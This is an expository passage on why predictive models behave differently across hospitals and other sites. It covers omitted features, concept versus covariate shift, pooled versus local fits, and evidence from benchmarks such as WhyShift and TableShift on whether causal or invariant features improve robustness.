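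The shrinkage can differ between sites because v can. Suppose the three hospitals predict whether tomorrow's blood sugar will be dangerously high, and the true log-odds are X + Z. Given X, the variance of Z is 0.64 at A, 0.96 at B and 0.36 at C, so the shrinkage factors are about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.94. The coefficients on X alone become 1.45, 0.69 and 0.19 instead of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Here the shrinkage is small compared with the differences that the correlations produce. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini, 2023) derives the combined effect of leaving out a continuous confounder, and under some simplifying assumptions the result resembles the linear formula.

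Sociologists found the same problem when comparing groups of people. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that groups with different amounts of unexplained variation can have different coefficients even when the true effects are equal. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, extends the warning to comparisons between samples, time points and models with different variables. So if two hospitals fit logistic models to the same shared features and get different coefficients, they can't conclude that the features affect their patients differently.

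The shrunken coefficient is the right one for a model without Z. The mistake is to take the coefficients from a model that includes Z and leave out only the Z term. Pavlou and colleagues simulated a similar mistake, using 20 centres with different baseline risks. They fitted a model with an effect for each centre, then made predictions for new centres with that effect set to zero. When the centres varied most, the calibration slope was 0.79. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. Rescaling the coefficients with the formula raised the slope to 0.96, as did fitting a model that ignored the centres from the start.

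### Why it looks like concept shift

In the first blood sugar example, the distribution of tomorrow's reading given both X and Z is identical at all three hospitals. A model with X alone estimates a different quantity, which averages over the steroid doses that patients with that X receive:

P_k(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P_k(Z = z | X)

Only the second factor on the right differs between hospitals, so P(Y | X) differs too. This is concept shift by definition, even though steroids and sugar affect the body the same way at A as at C. Reddy and colleagues describe how a change in a hidden variable can shift the features and their relation to the outcome at the same time.

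The shift can also be impossible to notice from the features. Blood sugar has the same mean and variance at A, B and C, so a new hospital that checked whether its patients resemble the training data would find nothing wrong. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests an extreme case, scrambling the outcome labels in the test data while leaving the features alone, with a monitor that looks for harmful shifts in the features of incoming data. On nine of ten datasets, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the monitor's ability to detect a shift stayed within 0.03 AUROC of its level without one. No site would scramble its labels like this, but in milder cases too, the features alone can't show that their relationship to the outcome has changed.

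For the same reason, reweighting the training data, a common remedy for covariate shift, doesn't fix the problem. It gives more weight to training patients whose features are common at the new site, but Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that this can't correct the coefficient when a hidden factor caused the shift. Hospital A could weight its patients until their blood sugar readings matched any other hospital's, but its patients with high readings would still be the ones on high doses of steroids, and the coefficient would still be 1.6.

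Features that a site records for only some patients can cause similar trouble. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) considers a case where only the features staff observe and the time since the last visit change, while the patients and the underlying relationships stay the same. The recorded data still show both covariate shift and concept shift. A model trained on missing values from a hospital that tests only its sickest patients will therefore predict poorly from missing values at one that tests everyone.

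### Differences that no feature would remove

Some differences between sites would remain even if every site recorded everything. Suppose nurses at one hospital give extra insulin overnight to anyone whose blood sugar was high that day. A high reading there predicts a smaller rise than elsewhere, so β itself is lower. The nurses give the insulin after the model makes its prediction, so the model can't use the dose as a feature.

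Differences in how sites code the outcome cause a similar problem. If one hospital counts only patients who return to its own wards as readmitted, and another also counts returns to other hospitals, identical patients at the two hospitals have different chances of a recorded readmission. No fact about the patients explains this difference, so the hospitals have to agree on a definition or the model has to treat them differently. A feature that identifies the hospital lets the model do this, but if it can change the effects of the other features, the result is much like having separate coefficients for each hospital.

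Some policies provide information that can be recorded before the prediction, but others do not. The steroid dose also results from a policy, but each patient's dose exists before the prediction, so recording it solves the problem. The same is true of a state's income limit for food stamps.

Nobody can tell from X and Y alone whether the coefficients 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 come from a dropped feature or from three hospitals where β really differs. The most direct test is to collect the suspected feature for at least some patients at every site, refit the models with it and see whether the coefficients converge. If they don't, either the group picked the wrong feature or the sites differ in a way that adding features won't remove.

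### How often it happens in real data

The broadest evidence comes from *WhyShift*, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They built it from American census records and traffic data, trained models at one place or time, and tested them at another. They then used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, the source of the West Virginia example, to split each loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift.

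The method compares the two sites on people whose feature values are reasonably common at both. It trains a classifier to predict which site a person comes from, then uses the classifier's output to reweight each site's records toward this common group. Reweighting gives both sites the same mix of features, so if the model still does worse at the second site, the difference must come from P(Y | X), and the method counts it as concept shift. The rest of the performance drop comes from differences between each site's own mix and the common one.

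| Trained on → tested on | Prediction | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Changed address in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
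| New York State, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues attribute more than half of the loss to concept shift in 87.2% of the 169 pairs where the loss exceeded 8 points. The paper is a little inconsistent, since its introduction gives the figure as 80% and it also reports 169 as the total number of pairs in the selected settings. Still, concept shift clearly dominated when models moved between places. It was much weaker over time within one state and between demographic groups in five older benchmarks, where a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as one trained on the smallest group itself. Liu and colleagues also warn that data from other fields, such as medicine, may behave differently.

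Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features cause much of this, and they tested the idea on one pair of places. Their income model used nine features and lost 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico. They fitted a model to each place and found that the two disagreed mainly on college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs usually depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish, so the team added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The loss fell to 2.1 points.

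In an earlier version of the paper, the improvement came almost entirely from Puerto Rico, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7%. In California it rose only from 81.7% to 81.8%, so a Californian team that tested the feature only on its own data would have had little reason to keep it. This fits the derivation, in which a feature's predictive value within a site is a poor guide to how much dropping it makes the relationship between the remaining features and the outcome differ across sites.

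This is only one example, though, and Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic vignette rather than a rigorous analysis. English proficiency may also have helped the model partly as a marker for living in a poorer economy, even if language itself wasn't the reason for the lower incomes. The same feature gave no significant improvement when the model moved from California to South Dakota, where the model had lost 9.9 points, about two-thirds of them to concept shift.

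The split between covariate and concept shift can't be calculated for feature values that no one at one of the sites has, because P(Y | X) is undefined there. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using only the region where the sites overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the ranges of the features don't match, and proposes a replacement that allows for the mismatch. The percentages in the table are therefore most reliable for pairs of places with similar populations, and less so for pairs like New York and Bogotá.

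In a larger follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 7,650 transfers of a model from one American state to another, across three census tasks, and again found mainly concept shift. They also tried to make up for missing variables with general knowledge. They wrote out each person's features as text, passed the text through a large language model, and trained a small neural network on the numerical representation it produced. Some versions added a description of the state's economy from Wikipedia.

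In the 500 transfers with the strongest concept shift, the text representation raised the average macro F1 score, which weights both outcomes equally, by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for changes of address compared with a neural network on the ordinary features, but lowered it for public insurance. Adding the Wikipedia descriptions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. One likely reason is that each model was trained on a single state, so it saw only one description and couldn't learn what a different one would imply.

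Further training on outcomes from the new state helped more when the concept shift was strong. Training on just 32 people from that state raised the public insurance score by an average of 1.2 points across all moves, but by 5.4 points across the 500 moves with the strongest shift.

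## What a single pooled model learns when sites differ

In the blood sugar example, today's reading has a coefficient of 1.6 at hospital A and 0.8 at hospital B, because their doctors use steroids differently. A pooled model without the steroid dose can have only one coefficient for today's reading, which is a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on how many records each hospital supplies and how widely its patients' readings vary.

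### How the site coefficients combine

Suppose first that every feature has a mean of zero at every site. Site k has n_k records, and Σ_k is the covariance matrix of its shared features. The least-squares coefficient for site k alone, θ_k, satisfies

n_k Σ_k θ_k = n_k Σ_XY,k

The pooled fit minimises the sum of all the sites' squared errors, so its equation is the sum of the sites' equations:

(n₁Σ₁ + … + n_KΣ_K) θ_pool = n₁Σ₁θ₁ + … + n_KΣ_Kθ_K

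Solving for the pooled coefficient gives

θ_pool = (n₁Σ₁ + … + n_KΣ_K)⁻¹ (n₁Σ₁θ₁ + … + n_KΣ_Kθ_K)

Each site's coefficients therefore get the weight n_kΣ_k. *Linear Model and Extensions* sets the proof as an exercise. *Divide-and-conquer methods for big data analysis* (Chen, Cheng and Xie, 2021) describes a use for this result when a dataset is too large for one computer. An analyst can split the records into blocks, fit each block separately and combine the coefficients with these weights, which gives the same coefficients as fitting all the records at once.

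With a single feature, each hospital's weight is its number of records times the feature's variance there. A and B have the same variance, so with equal numbers of patients the pooled coefficient is (1.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.2. If A supplied 9,000 records and B 1,000, it would be 1.52, close to A's own 1.6. If the hospitals had the same coefficients and equal numbers of records, but B's readings had twice the standard deviation of A's, B would have four times A's weight and the pooled coefficient would be 0.96.

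Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, has no exact formula of this kind, but Chen and colleagues give an approximation with the same structure. The approximation also multiplies each patient's contribution to the weight by p(1 − p), where p is the patient's predicted risk. A patient at 50% risk counts for 0.25 and one at 5% for about 0.05, so a site where the outcome is rare has less influence than you would expect from its number of records.

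The result holds only if every site's model has the same features. Becker and Wu (2007), in *The Synthesis of Regression Slopes in Meta-Analysis*, say that published studies virtually never meet this condition. They also mention a review of how much schooling raises earnings, in which controlling for ability raised the estimated return in American studies and lowered it in studies from other countries. Leaving out ability thus seems to have changed the coefficient on schooling in opposite directions in different places, as leaving out steroids does at A and B.

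### When the pooled coefficient has the wrong sign

Real sites also have different averages, and these differences affect the pooled coefficient if the model has a single intercept. On a plot of tomorrow's blood sugar against today's, each hospital's patients form a cloud, and the slope inside the cloud is that hospital's own coefficient. The pooled coefficient is a weighted average of these slopes and the slope of the line through the clouds' centres. The line's slope gets more weight the further apart the hospitals' averages are.

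Suppose B's readings average two units higher than A's today but three units lower tomorrow, because B gives everyone more insulin overnight. The slope between the hospitals is then −3/2 = −1.5. With equal numbers of patients, the variance of today's readings between hospitals is 1, the same as the variance inside them, so the pooled coefficient is the average of the slope inside the hospitals and the slope between them, (1.2 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.15. At both hospitals, patients with higher readings today tend to have higher readings tomorrow, but the pooled model predicts that they will have slightly lower readings tomorrow than other patients.

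This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) shows that a correlation reverses exactly when the between-group part has the opposite sign to the within-group part and is larger in magnitude. In one of its examples, the correlation is +0.63 inside every group, but the group averages lie on a falling line and the differences between them account for about 75% of the variance, so the overall correlation is −0.60.

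Giving each hospital its own intercept removes the between-hospital part and brings the coefficient back to 1.2, but estimating a new hospital's intercept requires outcomes from that hospital. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, recommends a related method from Mundlak (1978), which adds each group's average as an extra feature. A new hospital can calculate its average blood sugar straight away. However, two hospitals provide only two averages, far too few to estimate their effect with any confidence.

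With two or more features, pooling can reverse a coefficient's sign even if all the averages are equal across sites. Take two hospitals of the same size and two features with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8 at the first hospital and −0.8 at the second. The first feature has a coefficient of 0.2 at both hospitals, while the second feature's coefficient is −1 at the first hospital and 1 at the second. The pooled fit gives the first feature a coefficient of −0.6 and the second a coefficient of 0. The first feature's coefficient has the wrong sign because it absorbs the effect of the second feature. A pooled model's coefficients could therefore be badly misleading about what happens at each site.

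### Feature loss and heterogeneity loss

At site k, the pooled model's squared error is the error of the site's own best model on the same features, plus

(θ_k − θ_pool)ᵀ Σ_k (θ_k − θ_pool)

For one feature with variance 1, this is the squared difference between the two coefficients. Now the hospital averages are all equal again, and the noise in tomorrow's reading has variance 1. The group trains its pooled models on plenty of data, half from A and half from B, and C later uses them unchanged. The table compares the squared errors for each combination of features and fit.

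| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full features, local fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full features, pooled fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared features, local fit | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| Shared features, pooled fit | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| No features, predict the hospital's average | 4.20 | 2.60 | 1.40 |

The feature loss is the increase in error from using only the shared features, with the model still fitted locally. It is 0.64 at A, 0.96 at B and 0.36 at C. The heterogeneity loss is the further increase from replacing the local fit with a pooled one, and it is 0.16 at A, 0.16 at B and 1.00 at C. At A and B, most of the added error comes from missing information, so refitting the model locally on the shared features would remove little of it. At C, most of it comes from the pooled coefficient, which is 1.2 when it should be 0.2. The pooled model's error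 at C is 2.36, much worse than the 1.40 from predicting C's average for everyone.

Adding C's records to the pool, with three hospitals of equal size, gives a pooled coefficient of 0.87. The error at C falls to 1.80, which is still worse than predicting the average, and the error at A rises from 1.80 to 2.18. B's error falls to 1.96, the same as with its own model, but only because B's coefficient is near the middle of the three.

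The pooled fit on full features does as well as the local fits because β and γ are the same at every hospital. It would do worse if the coefficients differed. Suppose steroids had no effect, and β was 1.6 at A and 0.8 at B. The pooled coefficient on blood sugar alone would still be 1.2 and the heterogeneity loss would still be 0.16, but adding the steroid dose to the pooled model would only reduce its average error from 1.16 to 1.13. A hospital that only compares its full local model with a pooled model on shared features sees the combined loss from missing features and differing coefficients, so it can't tell whether to collect a missing feature, refit the coefficients or do both.

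C's problem is a special case of a general result. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* splits the squared error at a centre that supplied no training data into three parts: error in estimating the average coefficients, variation between centres, and ordinary noise. More training data reduces only the first part. In the paper's simulations, the standard deviation was 2 for the centres' baselines and 1 for the noise, so no model without local data could get below an error of 5. With ten centres, ordinary pooled regression had an error of 6.72 when trained on 50 records and 5.48 when trained on 1,000. When the 1,000 records came from 50 centres, the error was 5.09. Adding centres therefore improved predictions at a new centre more than adding patients at the same centres.

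The error grew quickly once a coefficient varied as well. When the standard deviation of one feature's coefficient across centres rose from 0.5 to 2, the pooled regression's error rose from 5.93 to 10.28, and no amount of data could have brought it below 9. A model with random effects, which allows for differences between centres during training, did slightly better in every scenario. Researchers often don't account for these differences. The paper cites a review in which 39 of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk ignored the grouping of patients by centre.

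### How many records a local model needs

All the errors in the table assume unlimited data. A real local model has to estimate its coefficients from one site's records, and the resulting error is the main argument for pooling. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for linear regression, part of which they credit to Breiman and Freedman (1983):

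expected squared error = σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

As before, p is the number of features and n the number of records, but σ² now also includes the variance due to any features left out of the model. Estimating the coefficients therefore adds σ²p / (n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. The formula assumes that the outcome is linear in the features, that the features and the noise are normally distributed, and that n is at least p + 2. Belkin and colleagues also assume that the features are independent, but correlation among the features in the model doesn't change the result, because replacing them with uncorrelated linear combinations leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged.

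The simpler σ²p/n used earlier is a good approximation when there are many more records than features. With 50 features and 5,000 records, both formulas give an increase in error of about 1%. With 60 records, the simple formula gives an increase of 83% and the exact one gives more than 550%.

Suppose every model in the blood sugar example has 50 features, the errors with perfect coefficients are the same as in the table, and the pool still has unlimited data. A local model trained on n records at A with the full features has an expected error of 1.00 × (1 + 50 / (n − 51)), which drops below the pooled model's 1.80 at about 114 records. A local model with only the shared features has an expected error of 1.64 × (1 + 50 / (n − 51)) and needs about 564 records to do the same.

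| Hospital | Records needed with full features | Records needed with shared features only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 114 | 564 |
| B | 96 | 664 |
| C | 88 | 120 |

So A needs about five times as many records to justify a local model if that model can't use A's local features. C needs the fewest because the pooled model predicts so poorly there. But a local model at C that used only the shared features would need about 1,750 records to do better than predicting the average, because blood sugar alone explains so little there.

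These numbers depend heavily on how much the sites differ. If the coefficients at A and B were only 0.25 apart instead of 0.8, A's local model on shared features would need about 5,300 records to beat the pooled one, and if the coefficients were equal, it never would. A real pooled model also has estimation error. With a pool of 2,000 records, its error would rise by roughly 0.05, which would lower the number of records A needs from 564 to about 440. Local teams can also shrink their coefficients toward zero, as in ridge regression, which helps most when data are scarce, so the formula probably overstates how badly a careful local model would do with 60 or 100 records.

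An organisation can also fit one model per site and average the predictions. *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction* (2019) finds that pooling the data predicts better when the sites are similar, and averaging predicts better once their differences pass a certain point. The paper derives that point exactly for least squares and ridge regression, and uses simulations for other methods, such as random forests and neural networks. In the blood sugar example, averaging the models from A and B gives a coefficient of 1.2 however many records each hospital has. If A had nine times as many records as B, pooling would give a coefficient of 1.52 and an error at C of 3.10, compared with 2.36 for averaging. Averaging limits the influence of large sites, but its coefficient still suits neither A nor B.

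Cheng, Huling and Chen (2022), in *Meta-analysis of individualized treatment rules via sign-coherency*, propose a compromise between pooled and separate fits. Their method learns a treatment rule for each site but penalises a feature if its coefficients have opposite signs at different sites. They argue that a small rise in blood pressure shouldn't favour a treatment at one site and count against it at another. In their simulations, the method beat both pooled and separate fits when the sites differed moderately. Assuming that signs agree across sites may be reasonable for treatment effects, but it is riskier for predicting outcomes, where dropping one feature can reverse the sign of another's coefficient.

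### Length of stay at four Boston hospitals

Signs do differ in real records. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* compares four hospitals that all belong to Mass General Brigham, serve the Boston area and feed their records into the same database. The study covers about 51,000 hospital stays: 29,845 at McLean, which is a psychiatric hospital, 18,772 at Massachusetts General, 1,406 at Brigham and Women's and 1,053 at Faulkner.

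The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression at each hospital to predict readmission for any cause within 30 days. The table shows the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with higher odds of readmission, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Feature | Massachusetts General | McLean | Brigham and Women's | Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
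| Age, per year | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.987* | 0.999 |
| Male | 1.400* | 1.104* | 1.144 | 1.012 |
| Black (compared with white) | 0.952 | 0.930 | 1.232 | 1.105 |
| Asian (compared with white) | 0.785 | 1.065 | 1.509 | 1.839 |
| Other race (compared with white) | 0.765* | 0.941 | 1.316 | 0.921 |
| Psychosis | 0.493* | 0.930 | 1.047 | 1.394 |
| Mood disorder | 0.598* | 1.025 | 1.026 | 1.123 |
| Anxiety | 0.631* | 1.095* | 0.773 | 1.307 |
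| Substance use disorder | 0.403* | 0.627* | 1.084 | 1.006 |
| Length of stay, per day | 0.981* | 1.000 | 1.013* | 1.010* |

Ten extra days in hospital are associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General, 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's, 10% higher odds at Faulkner, and almost no difference at McLean. The reversal for anxiety is larger and occurs between the two big hospitals, where the estimates are precise. Much of the other disagreement could be noise, because the two small hospitals' intervals are very wide (0.84 to 2.28 for psychosis at Faulkner, for example).

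The researchers didn't fit a pooled model, but the weighted-average result gives a rough idea of what it would have learned about length of stay. McLean has the most stays, and the standard deviation of their length is 50.5 days, compared with 15.6 at Massachusetts General. If we ignore the other features and the differences in hospital averages, McLean would supply about nine-tenths of the weight. A few extremely long stays presumably account for much of that, since the median stay at McLean is only 8 days. The pooled odds ratio would be almost exactly 1, so the model would make almost no use of length of stay. Yet in the random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that the researchers also fitted, length of stay was by far the most important feature at Massachusetts General, where scrambling it lowered accuracy by 0.175, more than ten times as much as scrambling any other feature.

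The researchers trained each model on patients from one hospital, using samples of equal size, and tested it at all four. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of readmissions that a model predicts with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.661 at a model's own hospital and 0.616 at the others. Reweighting the training patients to resemble those at the test hospital brought no substantial improvement, so differences in the mix of recorded features don't seem to explain the loss.

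The study's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that reliable prediction requires site-specific models. The local logistic model had an AUROC of 0.678 at Massachusetts General but 0.6 or less at the other three hospitals, so those three had no good local model to give up. A random forest trained at McLean also ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as the forest trained there, even though the two hospitals' logistic coefficients are very different.

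The hospitals may share one curve relating risk to length of stay, which straight-line models would fit differently at each, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that at Massachusetts General the risk may first fall with length of stay and then rise, with most patients on the falling part. However, stays at Brigham and Women's were about as short, with a median of 5 days compared with 6 at Massachusetts General, and the coefficient there was positive.

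### Telling patient mix from context

Behrens and colleagues described how a shared curve can produce different coefficients, and they propose a way to check for this. They call differences in case mix "covariate shift" and differences in context "concept shift".

The method first uses a neural network to compress each patient's measurements into a few coordinates, so that patients with nearby coordinates have a similar relationship between measurements and outcome. Then, at each patient's position, it fits a small regression for every site, using that site's nearby patients. Finally, it averages the sites' regressions at each position to get a reference. Changes in the reference from one position to another reflect differences between types of patient. The difference between a site's regression and the reference at the same position is that site's context effect.

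Behrens and colleagues tried this on 300 records from a trial in chronic lung disease, 200 from one centre and 100 from the other. They used 38 lung and other physiological measurements to predict a score for how much the disease affected each patient. Three of the network's six coordinates accounted for most of the variation in coefficients, and context explained 96%, 74% and 80% of the variation in these three. The difference between the centres' average predictions also came almost entirely from context, which accounted for 18.6% of the total variance in predictions, while case mix accounted for 0.24%.

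Shuffling the centre labels at random reduced the share due to context to about 1.4%, so the method doesn't find context effects everywhere. Predicting each centre's patients with the other centre's model roughly doubled the squared error. Part of the result depends on the training procedure, which rewards the network for keeping the sites' relationships distinct. With a network trained only to reconstruct the measurements, the context share was 9.5%, half the original share but still well above the shuffled result.

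The method needs patients with similar measurements at both sites, because without them it can't distinguish a context effect from a bad extrapolation. It also gives no formal test of whether case mix or context matters more, and the only demonstration so far used two centres. The compressed coordinates lose some information too. On held-out patients, they explained 32% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 45% for a random forest on the original measurements.

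For a group that has dropped features, the method's most serious limitation is that it can misclassify an unmeasured difference between patients as context. In the blood sugar example, it would classify the gap between 1.6 and 0.8 as context, which would steer the hospitals toward separate or locally adjusted models. These would remove the heterogeneity loss but not the feature loss, whereas recording the steroid dose would remove both.

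## Whether fewer, more stable features make a model more robust

In the blood sugar example, the hospitals could fix their pooled model by recording the steroid dose, because its absence made their coefficients differ. Much of the research on moving models between sites instead recommends removing features and keeping only those that have the same relationship to the outcome everywhere. On this view, modelers should drop local features first, because these often reflect the site more than the patient.

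### Features that reflect habits

The most persuasive examples are features that predict well for the wrong reason. In *Prediction across healthcare settings*, having a calcium test or a height measurement predicted admission because of local routines, not because of the patient's calcium level or height. At a hospital that orders calcium tests for everyone, the model that used the calcium test would raise every patient's predicted risk.

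In the same study, distance travelled was also related to admission at Boston Children's Hospital, a national referral centre, where 11% of patients who travelled less than 10 miles were admitted, compared with about 50% of those who travelled 100 miles. Distance had no such relationship with admission at South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in the same state. At South Shore, 50% of patients who had an electrocardiogram within the first hour were admitted, compared with 19% of the rest, while at the two children's hospitals the number of early laboratory tests predicted admission.

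A chest X-ray seems safer, since it shows the patient's lungs and any hospital can take one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai in New York, and from both. They tested these models on new X-rays from the two sites and from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The table gives the AUROC at each site.

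| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed the AUROC inside either one, but on a mixture of X-rays from the two, the jointly trained network reached 0.931. It could do this by telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays, and ranking X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixture. Telling the hospitals apart doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai judge which patients there have pneumonia.

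To test this explanation, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients in which the hospitals differed only in their pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixture. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network did better on the mixture but not in Indiana.

Still, the jointly trained network had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana. Its lead could be due to chance, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the interval for the network's AUROC is wide (0.745 to 0.885). But there is no sign that the shortcut made pooling worse than training at one hospital.

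### The invariance argument

The proposed remedy is to look for features whose relationship to the outcome doesn't depend on the site. A set of features S is invariant if

P_j(Y | X_S) = P_k(Y | X_S) for all sites j and k

A model that uses only an invariant set faces no concept shift, so one fit can serve every site.

The causes of the outcome are the obvious candidates for stable features. Suppose that sun exposure and inherited risk cause skin cancer in the same way everywhere. People in sunny places get more exposure, but two people with the same exposure and inherited risk have the same chance of cancer wherever they live. A symptom's link to cancer may vary, because doctors may notice or record the symptom differently from place to place.

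*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the strongest form of the argument, a theorem that a predictor using only the causal features achieves the best possible worst-case error however the sites vary. Such a guarantee requires every cause of the outcome to be among the features and the mechanism that produces the outcome to be the same at every site, as Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* The guarantee concerns only the worst case, so another model may do better at any particular site.

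*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that shows how much these conditions matter. The outcome is the sum of two causes and some noise. Each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. At a new site, both causes and the first symptom shift upward by t, while the second symptom behaves as before. The table shows the squared error at the new site for models trained on plenty of data from the old site.

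| Features used | Squared error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First cause only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The model with all four features is the best of these until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model with only the causes until about 2.4, which is well over two standard deviations of the noise. Using only the causes therefore sacrifices a lot of accuracy for protection that is needed only when the shift is large. The best protected model also uses a symptom, but choosing it requires knowing which symptom will stay stable. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of data from the old sites can establish this, because the next site may shift in a way that the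 old ones never did.

The last row shows what happens when a cause is missing from the model. Invariant causal prediction finds every set of features that looks stable across the training sites and keeps only the features that appear in every set. If the training sites differ only in the first cause, the method keeps that cause alone. When the second cause then shifts at the new site, the model cannot account for that shift because it leaves the second cause out.

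Today's reading has the same problem in the blood sugar example. It is a cause of tomorrow's reading, but its coefficient is 1.6 at A, 0.8 at B and 0.2 at C because the model omits another cause, the steroid dose. A strict invariance rule would therefore discard today's reading too, and each hospital would predict an average. Compared with the pooled model trained at A and B, this would reduce C's error if C's own average were known, but it would raise B's error and more than double A's, from 1.80 to 4.20.

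### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the outcome, and those where the effect could run both ways. In the diabetes task, they classed education and sex as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning the outcome causes it.

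They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees (ensembles of decision trees built one after another), neural networks and methods designed for generalisation. Each task used some domains for training and another for testing. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy, to within error bars, both inside and outside the training domains. In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with causal features. Accuracy dropped less with causal features only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

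The strictly causal sets were often very small, which weakens this comparison. Only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality task counted as causal, as did 4 of the 23 in the income task. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and in 15 tasks their drop in performance between domains was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. So removing the other features did little to improve robustness, but it usually did little harm.

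The team also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set outside the training domains. The exceptions were all in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly and the test data come from different schools. Every subset that did better there left out the skill that the question tests. Dropping that feature helped, but it was one of the clearest causes in the study, so the invariance argument would have kept it.

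Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the study didn't test the theory. They looked at three of the tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. Many features labelled causal had the largest concept shifts, including race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features had hardly any. If the relationship between a feature labelled causal and the outcome changes between places, either the label is wrong or hidden variables are interfering.

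Nastl and Hardt also built a synthetic dataset in which the effect of the non-causal features keeps its size but reverses its sign at the test site. The causal model predicted better in that case and worse when nothing reversed. The point about theory is fair, and they agree that their results don't contradict the theory. But if careful researchers using the literature can't identify the stable features, a hospital's data team will probably struggle too.

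Methods that search for stable relationships automatically have done no better. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, most of which Nastl and Hardt later reused. One method was invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between domains by lowering accuracy in the training domains, not by raising it in the new one. Models that were more accurate in the training domains also tended to be more accurate in the new domain, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and models.

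The loss of accuracy in TableShift went with changes in how common the outcome was (a correlation of about 0.7), while concept shift had no clear relationship with it. This seems to conflict with WhyShift, where concept shift dominated when models moved between places, but the two benchmarks mostly measure different things. Most TableShift domains are groups of people, such as patients with a different type of insurance or people with a different level of education. Only three tasks split by region, and a tuned boosted-tree model lost little accuracy in them, though it lost far more in ASSISTments, which splits by school:

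| Task | New domain | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
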